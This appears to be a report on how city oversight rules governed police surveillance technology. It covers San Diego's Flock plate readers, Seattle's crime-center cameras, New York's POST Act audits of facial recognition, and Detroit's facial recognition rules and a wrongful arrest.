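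The crime figures are weaker evidence. Car thefts fell by more than 21% in 2024 and by another 22% in 2025, but the first cameras went up in July 2024, so they can't explain any decline in the first half of that year. The department acknowledged that causation was hard to establish and that it lacked some useful data from before it had the readers, such as how long investigations took.

There were 244,000 searches and 361 cases in which the department credited the readers with making a significant difference, or about 676 searches per case. Many searches would have been repeated attempts to find the same car, and others would have helped in smaller ways. Still, most searches did not lead to a success the department thought worth recording.

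In December 2025 the police persuaded the council to renew its approval of license plate readers. Chief Scott Wahl told the council that the department had expanded its audits and tightened its data-sharing rules. The police reported about 600 investigations and more than 400 arrests since 2024, according to Axios' *San Diego approves continued license plate reader use* (2025).

### The vote on November 16

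Ten months later, on October 13, Councilmember Stephen Whitburn, who had voted for the cameras in 2025, said he wanted to end the Flock contract (McWhinney, 2026, *Council Now Has Anti-Flock Majority*). The council's budget committee voted unanimously on October 21 to advance the cancellation. But Mayor Todd Gloria could still veto it (Bowen, 2026, *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock ALPR*).

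In November, Voice of San Diego's *San Diego Police Used Flock to Surveil Officers, Domestic Violence Victim* (2026) reported that police officials had used the plate readers to track an officer and a domestic violence victim. They did so during an official investigation into the officer's alleged inappropriate relationship with the victim. The department said its internal affairs unit had used the readers in six such investigations and that its policy allowed this.

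The police had a plausible legal argument, since the ordinance exempts technology used for internal investigations of city employees. But the exemption's examples are things like GPS units in city vehicles, and the victim was not a suspect. It is doubtful that the exemption covers using a citywide camera network on a member of the public, and no court appears to have decided the question.

Two more council members who had supported the cameras in 2025, Raul Campillo and Marni von Wilpert, then changed sides. NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026) reported that this gave opponents enough votes to override a veto. Campillo had demanded only that the city immediately suspend the program and audit the police department's use of it. The mayor announced he would not veto a termination, and the council president moved the yearly review forward from December.

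On November 16, after hours of public comment that was almost all against Flock, the council voted 7 to 0, with two members absent, to withdraw the police department's authorization to use the plate readers and end the contract. It voted separately, 5 to 2, to withdraw approval for the streetlight video cameras, which had drawn much less criticism than the plate readers. Police had used video from the cameras in investigations 2,822 times in 2025. The council let the police keep dozens of other surveillance technologies.

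By noon the next day, every officer had lost access except for two administrators who were winding the system down. Data the police had already saved as evidence stayed in their files, and the city arranged with Flock to delete the rest, most of which would have expired within 30 days anyway. On November 20, Flock confirmed that it had disconnected its services. Ubicquia agreed to remove the hardware for free by February 1, 2027, according to Ludy (2026), in *San Diego begins process to remove Flock license plate cameras*.

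The police department's 2025 report also lists a second plate reader product, Vigilant, among its investigative tools. It is unclear whether the police can still use it.

### How much the ordinance did

The ordinance gave the council an easy way to end the program, but politics probably decided the vote. The council had kept the cameras after the same kind of review in December 2025, even though it already knew that the police had shared plate data with federal agencies, and its own privacy board had opposed the plate reader policy from the start. The new factors in 2026 were the national campaign against Flock, fear of the Trump administration's immigration crackdown, and the news about internal affairs. San Diego had also shut down its first cameras in 2020 without an ordinance.

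The ordinance still mattered because it let the council withdraw permission in a scheduled vote. Without it, the council might have had to find a breach of contract or wait for the agreement to expire. The yearly reports also gave both sides figures to argue over, and the board's pressure led to more audits. The lawsuit provision seems to have played little part in the outcome.

Ending the contract was a quick penalty, but it also took plate readers away from detectives who had followed the rules. The vote itself did not discipline the officials who had ordered the tracking or compensate the person they tracked. To get damages, that person would still have to sue and overcome the internal investigation exemption. The council also did not ban plate readers permanently. The police could propose another company's system, though they would need the council's approval again.

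Other councils reached different decisions about Flock in 2026. El Paso, Texas, ended its system, and New Bedford, Massachusetts, suspended its own. Cleveland renewed its contract. San Jose, which is under the same state law as San Diego, kept its cameras but tightened the rules.

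## Seattle: how police street cameras were approved, limited and reviewed

Seattle's police opened a real-time crime center fed by street cameras in 2025, with the city council's approval. Six days before San Diego's council voted to remove its streetlight cameras, Mayor Katie Wilson decided that Seattle should have more. Since the center opened, much of the argument has been about whether federal agencies could get the footage.

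### Two council votes

Seattle's surveillance ordinance, Chapter 14.18 of the Municipal Code, requires council approval for surveillance technology, as the ACLU's model bill does. The department seeking approval first writes a Surveillance Impact Report, and an advisory panel, the Community Surveillance Working Group, assesses the effects on privacy and civil liberties. After approval, the city's Inspector General reviews how the police use the technology, and the City Auditor reviews its use by other departments.

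The previous mayor, Bruce Harrell, proposed the police cameras as part of a crime prevention pilot. In July 2024 the working group urged the city not to install them, citing privacy and First Amendment rights. The Urbanist reported that the city's Office for Civil Rights also objected, warning of worse racial disparities. Neither could block the plan, and the council approved the cameras and the crime center's software that October.

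The center opened on May 20, 2025. On September 9, the council voted 7 to 2 to add cameras in three more areas: the Capitol Hill nightlife district, the streets around Garfield High School and the Stadium District. It also let the police use the transportation department's traffic cameras. The city treated these changes as a "material update" to the original report, so the working group received a notice but did not have to write a new assessment. The expansion therefore received less independent review before the vote than the pilot had.

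It also went ahead before anyone had evaluated the pilot. The original approval required the council to evaluate the program's results in 2026 and 2027, according to the Seattle City Council's *Council approves pair of public safety technology bills* (2025).

### What the police may record and keep

The first police cameras cover the downtown core around Third Avenue, Aurora Avenue North and the Chinatown-International District. There are 308 cameras at 62 locations, though city officials have often described them as 62 cameras. KIRO 7's *New report finds Seattle police camera network larger than previously reported* (2026) also counts 96 traffic cameras and 23 private ones, for a total of 427 that can send live video to the center. Owners have registered another 893 private cameras without connecting them.

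Staff at the center open these feeds in Fusus, a program from the police equipment company Axon, and save clips they need as evidence. They can search for things such as vehicles, bags and clothing colors, though in one test a search for a person in a gray shirt and gray pants returned a pigeon.

Some of the program's main limits are much firmer than others. New York University's Policing Project identified several of the weaknesses below in an audit that Wilson commissioned, which Barnett (2026) describes in *Long-Awaited Report Recommends Limits on Real Time Crime Center*.

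| Subject | Rule | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition | Banned | Part of the approved program |
| Purpose | "Serious and violent" crimes | Written, but police interpret it to include all kinds of misdemeanors |
| Ordinary footage | Deleted after five days | Unwritten practice; the ordinance allows 30 days |
| Footage saved as evidence | Kept indefinitely | Current police policy |
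| New Axon features | Off by default | Informal commitment from the company |
| Federal subpoena for immigration enforcement | Cameras off for 60 days | Council amendment from 2025 |

### Can outsiders still get the footage?

Deletion is the best protection, because nobody can obtain a recording that no longer exists. The police keep ordinary footage for five days, so a federal agent should not be able to get last month's ordinary footage of Third Avenue. But the police could extend that period to 30 days without changing any written policy. The auditors recommended making the five-day limit binding.

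Stated limits are also not always followed. In 2020 the Policing Project found that images from Baltimore's surveillance planes were being stored more or less indefinitely, despite a 45-day limit.

Clips saved as evidence are a bigger problem. Seattle's analysts saved 1,659 of them in 2025, and the five-day practice does not apply to them. A clip of a shooting may also show everyone who walked past. The auditors wanted the police to delete such clips once they no longer need them. This would cost little and reduce the footage that anyone could later demand.

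One of the two main ways outsiders can ask for footage is a public records request, which can be anonymous and does not have to give a reason. The police therefore may not know when a request comes from an immigration agent, which makes it hard for them to refuse to help immigration agents. Washington's public records law exempts some investigative records, so a request may fail. But an agency may not destroy a record while a request for it is pending, so someone who asks within five days can stop the footage from being deleted.

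The other way is a subpoena, a legal demand for records. Bob Kettle, who chairs the council's public safety committee, dismissed fears about footage stored on Axon's out-of-state servers. In Seattle City Council's *Public Safety Chair Kettle setting the record straight on misconceptions about technology* (2026), he argued that the city owns the data wherever it is stored, and that the Department of Homeland Security cannot get it for civil matters such as immigration unless it subpoenas the vendor. Critics worry about this exception, and the city would also depend on Axon to tell it about such a subpoena.

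The council responded in 2025 by adding the 60-day shutoff, but it voted down other amendments that would have kept cameras out of certain neighborhoods, according to KUOW's *Seattle expands video surveillance despite public concerns about potential abuse*. Switching off the cameras stops new recording but does not erase or withhold the footage that the subpoena covers. The shutoff might still discourage federal agencies from requesting footage, and it would limit what a second subpoena could obtain.

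According to Kettle's statement, the ordinance "requests" the shutdown, so the shutdown may not be mandatory. No one has tested this. The Everett Post reported that Kettle confirmed in spring 2026 that the city had not received a subpoena for its cameras or plate readers.

On March 31, 2026, the council unanimously approved a similar pause covering threats to reproductive and gender-affirming care as well as immigration enforcement, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Seattle City Council Passes Bills Limiting Immigration Inquiries Surveillance Use* (2026). The Stranger's *Two Anti ICE Bills One Public Safety Committee Meeting* reported that the measure applies to plate readers and was largely copied from the camera amendment. The measure would also start a review in which the council could end the plate reader program.

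Seattle's five-day retention limit protects most footage fairly well, provided the police follow it. The written limits on use mainly restrain the city's own officers and do much less to stop a federal agency from obtaining a saved clip on request.

### What the city's own reviewers found

Seattle's Office of Inspector General first covered the cameras in June 2025, in its *Consolidated Risk Surveillance Usage Review 2024*. The review relied on a survey about ten police technologies, and the office did not verify the answers. It covered 2024, before the crime center opened, so it could not have detected misuse there.

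The City Auditor's office reviewed the traffic cameras separately and reported a failure to comply with the surveillance ordinance (Bland and Thakorlal, 2025, *2024 Annual Surveillance Technology Usage Review*). The review came out three weeks after the council voted to share the cameras with the police. In a later follow-up, the office counted two of its eight recommendations as complete and six as pending.

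The Inspector General's next review, published around the end of September 2026, covered the center's first months. It found that 98% of the clips analysts saved in 2025 were connected to high-priority calls or to serious or violent crime. This is a good sign, but the figure covers only video that someone chose to save. An officer who used a live feed to spy on a former partner would probably not save the clip.

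That review and a new one from the City Auditor also found serious gaps. *Recent SPD Surveillance Audits Highlight Overreach, Vulnerabilities* (Sundberg, 2026) reported that the crime center had streamed video from traffic cameras without authorization and that the city had not set adequate safeguards for private cameras on the system. The reviewers also found that federal agencies had access to traffic camera data. An agency that already has access does not need a subpoena, so the 60-day shutoff might never take effect.

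The ordinance's annual reviews found these problems, while San Francisco's audit missed the problems with plate reader searches. But Seattle's reviews found them only after the police had connected the cameras, and a finding does not automatically lead to the cameras being disconnected.

### The outside audit

Wilson chose the Policing Project in March 2026 for an audit that cost about $500,000. South Seattle Emerald's *Who's Keeping an Eye on Seattle's Surveillance Cameras?* (2026) reported that critics questioned the group's independence. Seattle's police chief, Shon Barnes, sat on the group's advisory board until he resigned that month. Axon also funded the group's work on the company's AI ethics board between 2019 and 2022, but the group left that role after Axon announced plans for drones armed with Tasers.

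The published audit was somewhat critical of both the police and Axon, and made 19 recommendations. The most contentious was that police get a warrant before using stored footage to retrace someone's movements. Police could still check cameras at a crime scene or follow a suspect during an emergency without a warrant. Max Isaacs, the project's director of technology law and policy, said a warrant rule would not block justified investigations because police could always ask a judge for one.

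The auditors also called for fixes to AI searches that left no log, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NYU audit urges warrants for Seattle police surveillance video* (2026). Without a log, the Inspector General cannot check whether an officer searched for a stolen bag or for a protester's red jacket.

The audit did not cover cybersecurity or license plate readers, which the police had switched off to comply with a new state law. It also took no position on whether the center should continue or expand, according to KIRO 7's *Audit identifies gaps in safeguards for Seattle’s Real-Time Crime Center* (2026).

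### Whether the cameras reduce crime

The Policing Project called the evidence that such systems prevent or solve crime "thin". Seattle police say officers are three times more likely to arrest a suspect when the center's analysts help, and that the center assisted in 17 homicide cases in 2025 and helped close 10 of them. But the police count a case as assisted if an analyst took any action, such as checking one camera, even if that turned up nothing useful. As with Miami's crime center, the analysts may also have chosen easier cases.

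At Wilson's November announcement, Andre Sayles, the interim police chief, gave the cameras much of the credit for a June without homicides in Seattle. One month is far too short to show that. Most of the cameras had also been running for about a year by then, including during months with homicides.

The Seattle Mayor's Office (2025) announced that the Inspector General had hired researchers at the University of Pennsylvania to evaluate the program. The police were still waiting for results in March 2026, and none appear to have been published since. The department has said that success would include less violent crime and more public trust.

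Such studies are hard, according to Policing Project founder Barry Friedman, because researchers need a control group and some way to tell whether police would have solved a case anyway. Seattle made this harder by putting cameras where violent crime was concentrated. Crime in such places can fall after an unusually bad year even without new technology, so a simple before-and-after comparison would probably overstate the cameras' effect.

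On December 1, 2026, the police launched a public dashboard that they had promised in the 2024 impact report. It listed 4,708 events involving cameras so far that year. But Barnett (2026) pointed out in *Police Surveillance Dashboard Lacks Detail* that it counts almost any help from the center's staff as an event and groups police cameras with traffic and private ones. In the impact report, the police had also promised to publish the number of resulting police actions, including warrants and recovered stolen vehicles. The dashboard instead reports four broad outcomes, such as "arrest" and "assistance rendered", so residents still can't tell whether an arrest depended on the cameras.

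### Wilson's pause and reversal

Wilson had run for mayor as an opponent of surveillance. On March 19, 2026, she paused the expansion until the Policing Project finished its audit. She kept the existing cameras on, except for one with a view of a clinic that provides reproductive and gender-affirming care. The city would install the Stadium District cameras but leave them off unless there was a "credible threat".

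Kettle wanted the cameras on for the soccer World Cup in June. In *Councilmember Kettle criticizes CCTV camera ‘pause’ as unjustified* (Seattle City Council, 2026), he argued that Seattle was the only one of 11 host cities without a fully active camera system. Wilson agreed on June 5 to turn the cameras on for the tournament, then switched them off again in July despite Kettle's objections.

The council had authorized and funded these cameras, but the mayor could still keep them off for months. Approval under Chapter 14.18 lets the police use a technology but does not seem to require the mayor to deploy it. The strongest limit on Seattle's cameras for much of 2026 was therefore the mayor's decision, which she later reversed.

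On November 10, the day after the audit came out, Wilson approved the full expansion. She said police were short of staff and that their accounts had convinced her the cameras were useful, though she acknowledged that there had been no controlled experiment. Barnett (2026) reported in *Wilson Says Expanding Police Surveillance System Will Help Make Seattle* that she promised to shut the system down for at least 60 days if the city received a law enforcement request it could not legally refuse. That promise is broader than the council's amendment, which is limited to immigration, but a later mayor could drop it.

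Wilson did not adopt the warrant rule. She said Seattle's police do not use the center to track people after the fact, and a police spokesman said this was largely because following someone from camera to camera would be cumbersome. But Barnett's account of the audit describes officers going back through footage to follow suspects. If Wilson is right, a warrant rule would have hardly affected police work. It would also have been easier to adopt now than after better software makes such tracking routine.

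According to *Seattle Mayor Expands Police Camera Surveillance Today, With No Privacy Safeguards* (Attanasio, 2026), the city accepted many of the other recommendations, but the expansion was to start immediately, while the new safeguards were four to six months away. Wilson could have put the safeguards in place first, since the cameras had already been delayed eight months for the audit.

In mid-November, the council was considering legislation to restrict the rollout, according to KIRO 7's *Seattle residents express concerns over CCTV rollout* (2026). It is unclear whether the legislation passed. Sundberg's *How ICE continues to obtain WA state data* (2026) reported that later that month some council members signaled they wanted even more cameras.

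## New York City: a disclosure law audited by an inspector general

The Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act of 2020 is a disclosure law. It requires the New York City Police Department (NYPD) to publish a policy for each surveillance technology, but not to get the city council's approval, which Seattle required before police cameras could be installed. Aronczyk (2026), in *A look at how the NYPD built its surveillance system*, reported that the department paid for and adopted its systems without the kind of public oversight cities usually require. That overstates how common such oversight is, since only about two dozen places have an approval ordinance. An inspector general independent of the police audits the NYPD's published policies.

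### What the POST Act requires

The council passed the Act in June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd. It covers equipment, software and systems that can collect, keep, process or share video, audio, location, biometric or similar data, if the police operate them or direct someone else to. Biometric Update's *NYPD uses obtuse language to avoid revealing what surveillance biometrics it deploys* quotes the full definition. Because the definition includes processing, the Act probably covers software that only analyzes footage, which San Diego's ordinance exempts.

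The police must post a draft "impact and use policy" at least 90 days before they start using a new technology. The policy must cover ten subjects, including what the technology can do, who may use it, whether officers need a court's permission, how long the police keep the data and which outside agencies can get it. Residents have 45 days to comment. The police commissioner then has 45 days to consider the comments and publish a final version. If the police later upgrade the technology or find a new use for it, they must publish an addendum.

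The police can go ahead even if every comment opposes the technology. The Act itself also sets almost no limits. For instance, it requires the police to state how long they keep data but lets them choose the length. It has no penalty for a late or missing policy and no private right of action. A resident might still persuade a state court to order the police to publish a missing policy, but that would probably not end the surveillance.

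The police published final policies for their existing tools in April 2021. The facial recognition policy illustrates the effect public comment can have. Its draft said that the software does not use artificial intelligence or machine learning, which was almost certainly wrong. According to the list of changes in NYPD's *Facial Recognition* (2021), the police deleted the sentence after commenters pointed out that the industry has no standard definition of either term. The description of the software's capabilities in the 2026 version still mentions neither term.

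The auditor is the Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD, part of the city's anti-corruption agency, the Department of Investigation. Each year the office is supposed to assess whether the police follow their published policies, describe any violations it knows of or suspects, and recommend changes, but its second report came 18 months after its first. The police have to respond to the recommendations but can reject them.

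### Policies too broad to audit

The inspector general published the first audit in November 2022 and found that the police had largely complied with the Act. Biometric Update reported, however, that the auditors considered the policies mainly a rehash of existing rules. The auditors also found that the facial recognition policy met most of the legal requirements but gave minimal information about how the police used the software.

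The most important criticism in the NYC Department of Investigation's *An Assessment of NYPD's Response to the POST Act* (2022) was that the police had grouped related tools in a way that limited public oversight. If one policy covers a category of cameras, the police can buy a very different kind of camera and argue that they have already disclosed it. They then don't have to post a draft, wait 90 days or read any comments.

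Broad policies are also hard to audit. If a rule requires a supervisor to approve each search, an auditor can look for the approvals. A rule that limits a tool to legitimate law enforcement purposes gives the auditor much less to check, because almost anything a detective does at work fits it.

### Robots, GPS tags and drones

The grouping problem soon affected new tools. The second audit, which the city announced in the NYC Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD (OIG-NYPD) Issues Report* (2024), covered five tools that the police had introduced in 2023 without publishing a new policy for any of them. They included a four-legged robot nicknamed Digidog, a wheeled security robot that patrolled the Times Square subway station, and a device that shoots a GPS tag onto a fleeing car.

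The police argued that their existing policies already covered these tools. This argument has some basis, since a GPS tag is a GPS tracker however officers attach it. But someone who read a general policy on GPS trackers in 2022 would not have learned that police might start shooting the trackers at moving cars, so they would have had no reason to comment on the danger.

In December 2024 the inspector general reported that the police had greatly increased their use of drones without following the supervision and chain of command described in their own policy, according to Pozarycki (2024), in *NYPD's eye-in-the-sky drone program violated its own public disclosure policy*. An outdated policy can be worse than a vague one, because residents who read it may believe in safeguards that officers no longer apply.

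The police accepted most of the inspector general's recommendations. They accepted five from the May 2024 audit and rejected two, and they accepted or had already carried out ten on drones, according to Amsterdam News' *NYPD accepts majority of oversight recommendations* (2025). The inspector general made 24 recommendations across all its reports that year, including a report on a police unit unrelated to surveillance technology, and the police accepted 21.

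In April 2025 the NYC Department of Investigation reported that the police had fully implemented about half of the 240 recommendations made in the inspector general's reports over 11 years. These recommendations cover every aspect of policing that the office has examined, so the rate for surveillance could be higher or lower. A year later the number of recommendations had grown to 275, according to the NYC Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the New York City Police* (2026).

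### What the council changed in 2025

Council members questioned police officials about surveillance at a hearing in February 2025. Deputy Commissioner Gerber conceded that officers had not always followed department policies perfectly, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Clarification on facial recognition website and discussion of protocol breaches* (2025). Gerber had also cited the department's web page on facial recognition as an example of openness. Council member Tiffany Cabán pointed out that the page's statistics dated from 2019 and that it still showed police rules from 2020 instead of newer ones.

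The amendments the council passed that year largely addressed the inspector general's 2022 complaints. The police now have to publish a separate policy for each technology and name the outside agencies that receive its data. They also have to give the inspector general a list of the surveillance technologies they use and keep it up to date. A companion measure requires the police to regularly audit their own use of facial recognition.

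The list could matter most, because without one the inspector general can audit only the tools that the police choose to mention or others happen to notice. But the council did not give itself a vote on new technology or add a penalty. By September 2025 some members were already drafting bills to tighten the Act again, according to Amsterdam News' *Probe NYPD misuse of facial recognition, Legal Aid urges inspector general* (2025).

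The police revised their facial recognition policy on February 4, 2026, to comply with one of the amendments, Local Law 56. The new version names two software suppliers, DataWorks Plus and Idemia. Its section on sharing data still refers only to "other law enforcement agencies" and "partnering" agencies, so residents can't learn from it which agencies receive the results. The police may consider this wording sufficient because no outside agency has direct access to their system.

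### How a facial recognition search is supposed to work

The software compares a picture of an unknown person, called the probe image, with photographs from arrests and parole records. It does not search photographs from arrests that a court has sealed, and the police do not add probe images to the photographs it searches. The police say they do not run facial recognition on live video and that none of their cameras can do it.

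According to NYPD's *Facial Recognition* (2026), a search goes through these steps:

1. A detective submits the probe image with a case or complaint number.
2. A specially trained facial recognition investigator confirms that the policy permits the search and picks the best image. The investigator may crop, rotate or brighten it but may not alter the face.
3. The software produces a pool of similar faces.
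4. The investigator compares each one with the probe image by eye, looking at features such as ears, hairline, scars and tattoos. The detective runs a background check on the likely match.
5. Other facial recognition investigators review the choice.
6. A supervisor decides whether to approve it. If so, the detective gets a "possible match report", which warns that a match is not enough for an arrest or a warrant.

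The detective must then find other evidence before making an arrest. The procedure is fairly careful, at least on paper, and much more specific than the policies the auditors criticized in 2022.

The rules on when police may start a search are looser. Police can use the software to identify suspects, witnesses, victims, missing people, the dead, and people who can't or won't identify themselves, or to stop an imminent threat. They don't need a judge's permission, and the suspected crime doesn't have to be serious. The policy sets no fixed retention period for the results, and how long police keep them depends on how the case ends.

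A search of photos outside the arrest and parole collection needs special approval for the specific case. The 2023 policy, quoted in Legal Aid Society's *Violations of NYPD's Facial Recognition Policies* (2025), let the chief of department, the chief of detectives or the deputy commissioner for intelligence and counterterrorism approve it. The 2026 policy replaces "or" with "and", so all three now have to approve. If the police intended this change, the rule is now stricter, but they don't mention it in their note on the revision.

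### The arrest of Trevis Williams

In April 2025 police arrested Trevis Williams on an accusation that he had exposed himself to a woman in Manhattan, after facial recognition suggested him as a match. The suspect was about 5 feet 6 inches tall, and Williams is 6 feet 2. He spent two days in jail. His lawyer, Diane Akerman of the Legal Aid Society, told The Chief (*NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*) that prosecutors continued the case even after the defense gave them evidence that he had been nowhere near the scene. Prosecutors eventually dropped the case.

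When asked about the arrest, the police said they "cannot and will never make an arrest solely using facial recognition technology", according to ABC7 New York's *Man's wrongful arrest puts NYPD's use of facial recognition tech under scrutiny*. They may well have followed that rule with Williams. The New York Times reported that the woman picked his photograph out of a lineup, which gave detectives a second piece of evidence.

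But the second piece was not independent of the first. The software looks for people who resemble the person in the image, so if it picks the wrong man, he is likely to look like the right one, and a witness who sees his photo can easily make the same mistake. A lineup is a weaker test in these cases than it would be for a suspect detectives found through, say, a fingerprint. Detroit's police agreed in a court settlement not to make arrests on this combination alone, but New York's policy requires only "other corroborating evidence" that amounts to probable cause.

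The department's internal reviews might not have helped either. The policy tells investigators to compare only features of the face or head, plus marks and tattoos, so a second investigator and a supervisor could look at the same two faces and agree they were alike. An eight-inch difference in height should have come up in the detective's background check, but the policy doesn't tell the detective to compare height or find out where the suspect was at the time.

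Legal Aid has seen seven wrongful arrests involving facial recognition in five years, a small number for a police department that runs thousands of searches a year. The count includes only cases that Legal Aid's lawyers know about, and a person who pleads guilty to a minor charge may never learn that the case began with a software match.

### Searches outside the normal channel

Legal Aid, New York's largest group of public defenders, asked the inspector general in August 2025 to investigate the Williams case and others. It alleged that the police, particularly the Special Activities Unit, were using matches from photos outside the approved collection. It also alleged that the police got other city agencies to run searches that police rules forbid.

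The evidence for the second claim came from the Fire Department. Biometric Update's *Unlawful use of facial recognition by police erodes public trust in biometrics* reports that a fire marshal used Clearview AI, a search engine for faces built on photos from social media and other websites, to help police identify a protester. If police had run the search themselves, they would have needed special approval, because Clearview's photos are not arrest or parole photos. Their policy also says they don't use facial recognition to identify people at political rallies.

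It is unclear whether the POST Act covers a search like this. The Act applies to technology that the police operate or that someone else operates at their direction. If a detective asked the marshal to run the photo, there is a good argument that the Act applies. If the marshal offered to help, it probably doesn't, and the Fire Department has no duty under the Act to publish a policy. San Francisco's ban avoids this problem because it covers every city department.

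### The audit of November 2026

On November 17, 2026, the inspector general published an audit of facial recognition that included Legal Aid's letter. The audit again found that the police largely complied with the POST Act. It also found gaps in training, oversight and record keeping, according to The Chief, a newspaper that covers the city's public employees.

The department's Facial Identification Section, which handles ordinary requests from detectives, ran about 26,000 searches in 2025. That figure comes from *Biometrics* (2026), in which the facial recognition vendor CaraComp summarizes news coverage of the audit. From 2017 through 2019, the department used facial recognition in 22,000 cases, according to an Amnesty International figure that Biometric Update cites. One case can involve several searches, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable, but use has very probably grown a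 lot.

The audit's most serious finding was that about a third of the Intelligence Division's searches had not gone through the supervisor's review that the policy requires. CaraComp reports this finding inconsistently, in places applying it to the whole department. It seems to cover only the Intelligence Division, so it does not mean that a third of the 26,000 searches went unreviewed.

How bad this is depends on whether the searches found possible matches. Under the policy a supervisor reviews a possible match, so if a search found nobody, there may have been nothing to approve. But if many of the unreviewed searches produced a name, detectives received suspects no supervisor had approved. The figure also doesn't show how many matches were wrong.

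Still, the gap matters because the Intelligence Division is the only part of the department that may investigate political activity, under guidelines that grew out of a 1971 lawsuit over police spying on political groups. Ordinary robbery cases tend to end up in court, where a defense lawyer can question how the police identified the suspect. But intelligence work often leads to no charges, so a supervisor may be the only other person who ever looks at the match.

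The police also made nearly 100 approved requests to Customs and Border Protection, the federal border agency, for searches of outside photo collections. These requests are supposed to be exceptions that senior officials approve one at a time, but they have become fairly regular. Police policy prohibits sharing facial recognition information for immigration enforcement. But each request presumably involves sending the unknown person's photo to an agency that enforces immigration law, and the city has little control over how the agency uses it.

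Legal Aid said the audit confirmed its concerns, but it is less clear how far the audit supports the group's specific allegations of violations. The requests to the border agency show that police do go beyond arrest and parole photos, but they are allowed to do so when the search is approved.

### How the police can comply and still lack control

The police can largely comply with the POST Act's disclosure rules even though a third of searches did not get a required review, because those rules only require them to publish a policy that covers the required subjects. The facial recognition policy does that reasonably well. The inspector general is also supposed to check whether officers follow the policy, but the Act sets no consequence if they don't.

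This gives the police a reason to write vague policies. Auditors could count how often the Intelligence Division skipped the supervisor's review because that review is one of the clearest safeguards in the policy. If the police had promised only "appropriate oversight", the same searches might have produced no finding. The council's 2025 amendments make it harder to hide several tools in one policy, but can't do much about a separate policy that promises little.

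The police could also fix a mismatch by changing the policy to fit what officers already do. For example, they could publish a revision that exempts the Intelligence Division from the supervisor's review. The change would need public notice, but the police would make the decision. In San Francisco, the Board of Supervisors would have to pass an ordinance to weaken an approved policy in this way.

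The Act has still made some difference because it required the police to publish their rules. The inspector general could check the department against those rules, and Legal Aid could quote the department's own policy in its complaint. Under that policy, officers who misuse facial recognition can face discipline and possibly criminal charges. It is unclear whether anyone has been disciplined or charged over the unreviewed searches.

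Nadia Shihata, who heads the Department of Investigation, said the police had room to "strengthen transparency and control" of the technology. In early December, a police spokesperson said only that the police department was reviewing the audit. The city charter gives the police 90 days to respond formally to the inspector general's recommendations, so their response is due by mid-February 2027.

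## Detroit: facial recognition rules set by a police board and a court settlement

Detroit's police bought facial recognition software in 2017. In 2019 a civilian police board approved a policy on its use, in 2021 the city council passed a surveillance ordinance that also covers it, and in 2024 the city accepted stricter rules to settle a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom police had arrested after a false match.

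### From a gas station camera to a face search

Project Green Light began in 2016 at Detroit gas stations. Participating businesses pay for high-definition cameras, better lighting and a bright green light, and send live video to the police department's real-time crime center, according to Biometric Update's *Detroit police adding facial recognition to video crime monitoring program*. More than 900 businesses had joined by January 2024, according to WDET's *Detroit Evening Report* (2024).

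The facial recognition contract, signed in July 2017, cost $1,045,843 and covered software that could be set up to scan live video, WXYZ reported. James Craig, then police chief, said the department had never used it that way. In April 2019 Craig told the council that officers could run a search whenever they reasonably suspected a crime, violent or not. Officers could compare a face with mugshots and 40 million driver's license and state ID photos, according to Bridge Michigan's *Detroit Police opt for safety over privacy, as facial recognition approved* (2019).

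The software does not accept video, so a detective with footage of a robbery first needs a still of the suspect's face, from a Green Light business's camera or any other. According to the Detroit Police Department's *Facial Recognition Presentation to BOPC* (2024), the detective sends the still to the Crime Intelligence Unit, where an analyst checks that the policy permits a search and runs the still through the state police's photo system. As in New York, other staff and a supervisor review any likely match before the detective gets the name as a lead.

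### What the police board allowed in 2019

The Board of Police Commissioners has 11 members, most of them elected. It approved the department's first facial recognition policy by 8 votes to 3 on September 19, 2019 (Cwiek, 2019, *Detroit police commissioners approve facial recognition policy*). The ACLU (2019) objected that the board had voted without public comment.

The Detroit Police Department's *Facial Recognition* (2019) let officers run facial recognition searches only for suspects in robberies, sexual assaults, aggravated assaults, homicides and first-degree home invasions. Officers could not use the software on live or recorded video or on mobile devices, or to check immigration status. The ban on live use ruled out automatic alerts like those police in New Orleans received from a private camera network. Protesters had weaker protection, because the policy barred only searches based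 "solely" on someone's views or attendance at a lawful event.

The penalty for breaking the policy was dismissal. Police had to give the board weekly figures on searches and leads, report any confirmed violations and publish a yearly evaluation. They also needed the board's approval for any change to the policy.

The policy required detectives to investigate further after a match, but it did not define how much evidence they needed or mention photo lineups. A detective could therefore show a witness the matched person's photo in a lineup and count the witness's choice as the further investigation.

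### An ordinance with no clear remedy

The City of Detroit's *Ordinance No. 2021-17* (2021) requires the city council to approve surveillance purchases. The department must post a specification report, Detroit's name for an impact report, at least 14 days before the first hearing on a purchase. In addition to the usual weighing of benefits and costs, the council must find that the technology won't have a disparate impact on any group.

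The ordinance did little about the systems Detroit already had. BridgeDetroit, a local news outlet, reported in late 2023 that the city treated its older tools, including Green Light cameras and license plate readers, as exempt. Its reporter could not find any of the annual surveillance reports online, although the ordinance requires the council to post one every April.

In October 2025 the Michigan Court of Appeals narrowed that exemption in a case about gunshot sensors. The police had bought the sensors in 2020, and in 2022 they asked the council to extend and expand the contract. They posted the specification report on September 28, the day after the council approved the extension. The city argued that it didn't need a report for technology it already used. In *Eagan v. City of Detroit*, Judge Swartzle (2025) held that a technology counts as "previously approved" only if the council approved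 it under the ordinance, so both contracts needed the full process.

The residents who sued won on the main point, but Swartzle wrote that it was "not at all clear" that the ordinance gave them any remedy. The court left that question to the trial judge. BridgeDetroit reported that Detroit's top lawyer said the ruling did not void the use of the sensors, and that the larger contract was due to expire on June 30, 2026, anyway.

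The ruling may not bring facial recognition before the council either, because there may be no purchase to vote on. Detroit police say they have spent nothing on the technology since 2022 and now rely on the state police's system under an agreement.

### How police arrested Robert Williams

The arrest followed from a theft at a Shinola watch store in Detroit on October 2, 2018, the date given in the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023). The ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit* describes most of the steps:

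1. Police took a blurry still from the store's surveillance video and sent it to the state police.
2. The state police's search returned an expired driver's license photo of Williams as a possible match.
3. Detroit police put Williams's photo in a lineup of six and showed it to a loss-prevention contractor. The contractor had not been in the store that day and had only watched the same video.
4. The contractor picked Williams. The officer running the lineup already knew which photo showed the suspect, according to the ACLU's *The Computer Got it Wrong*.
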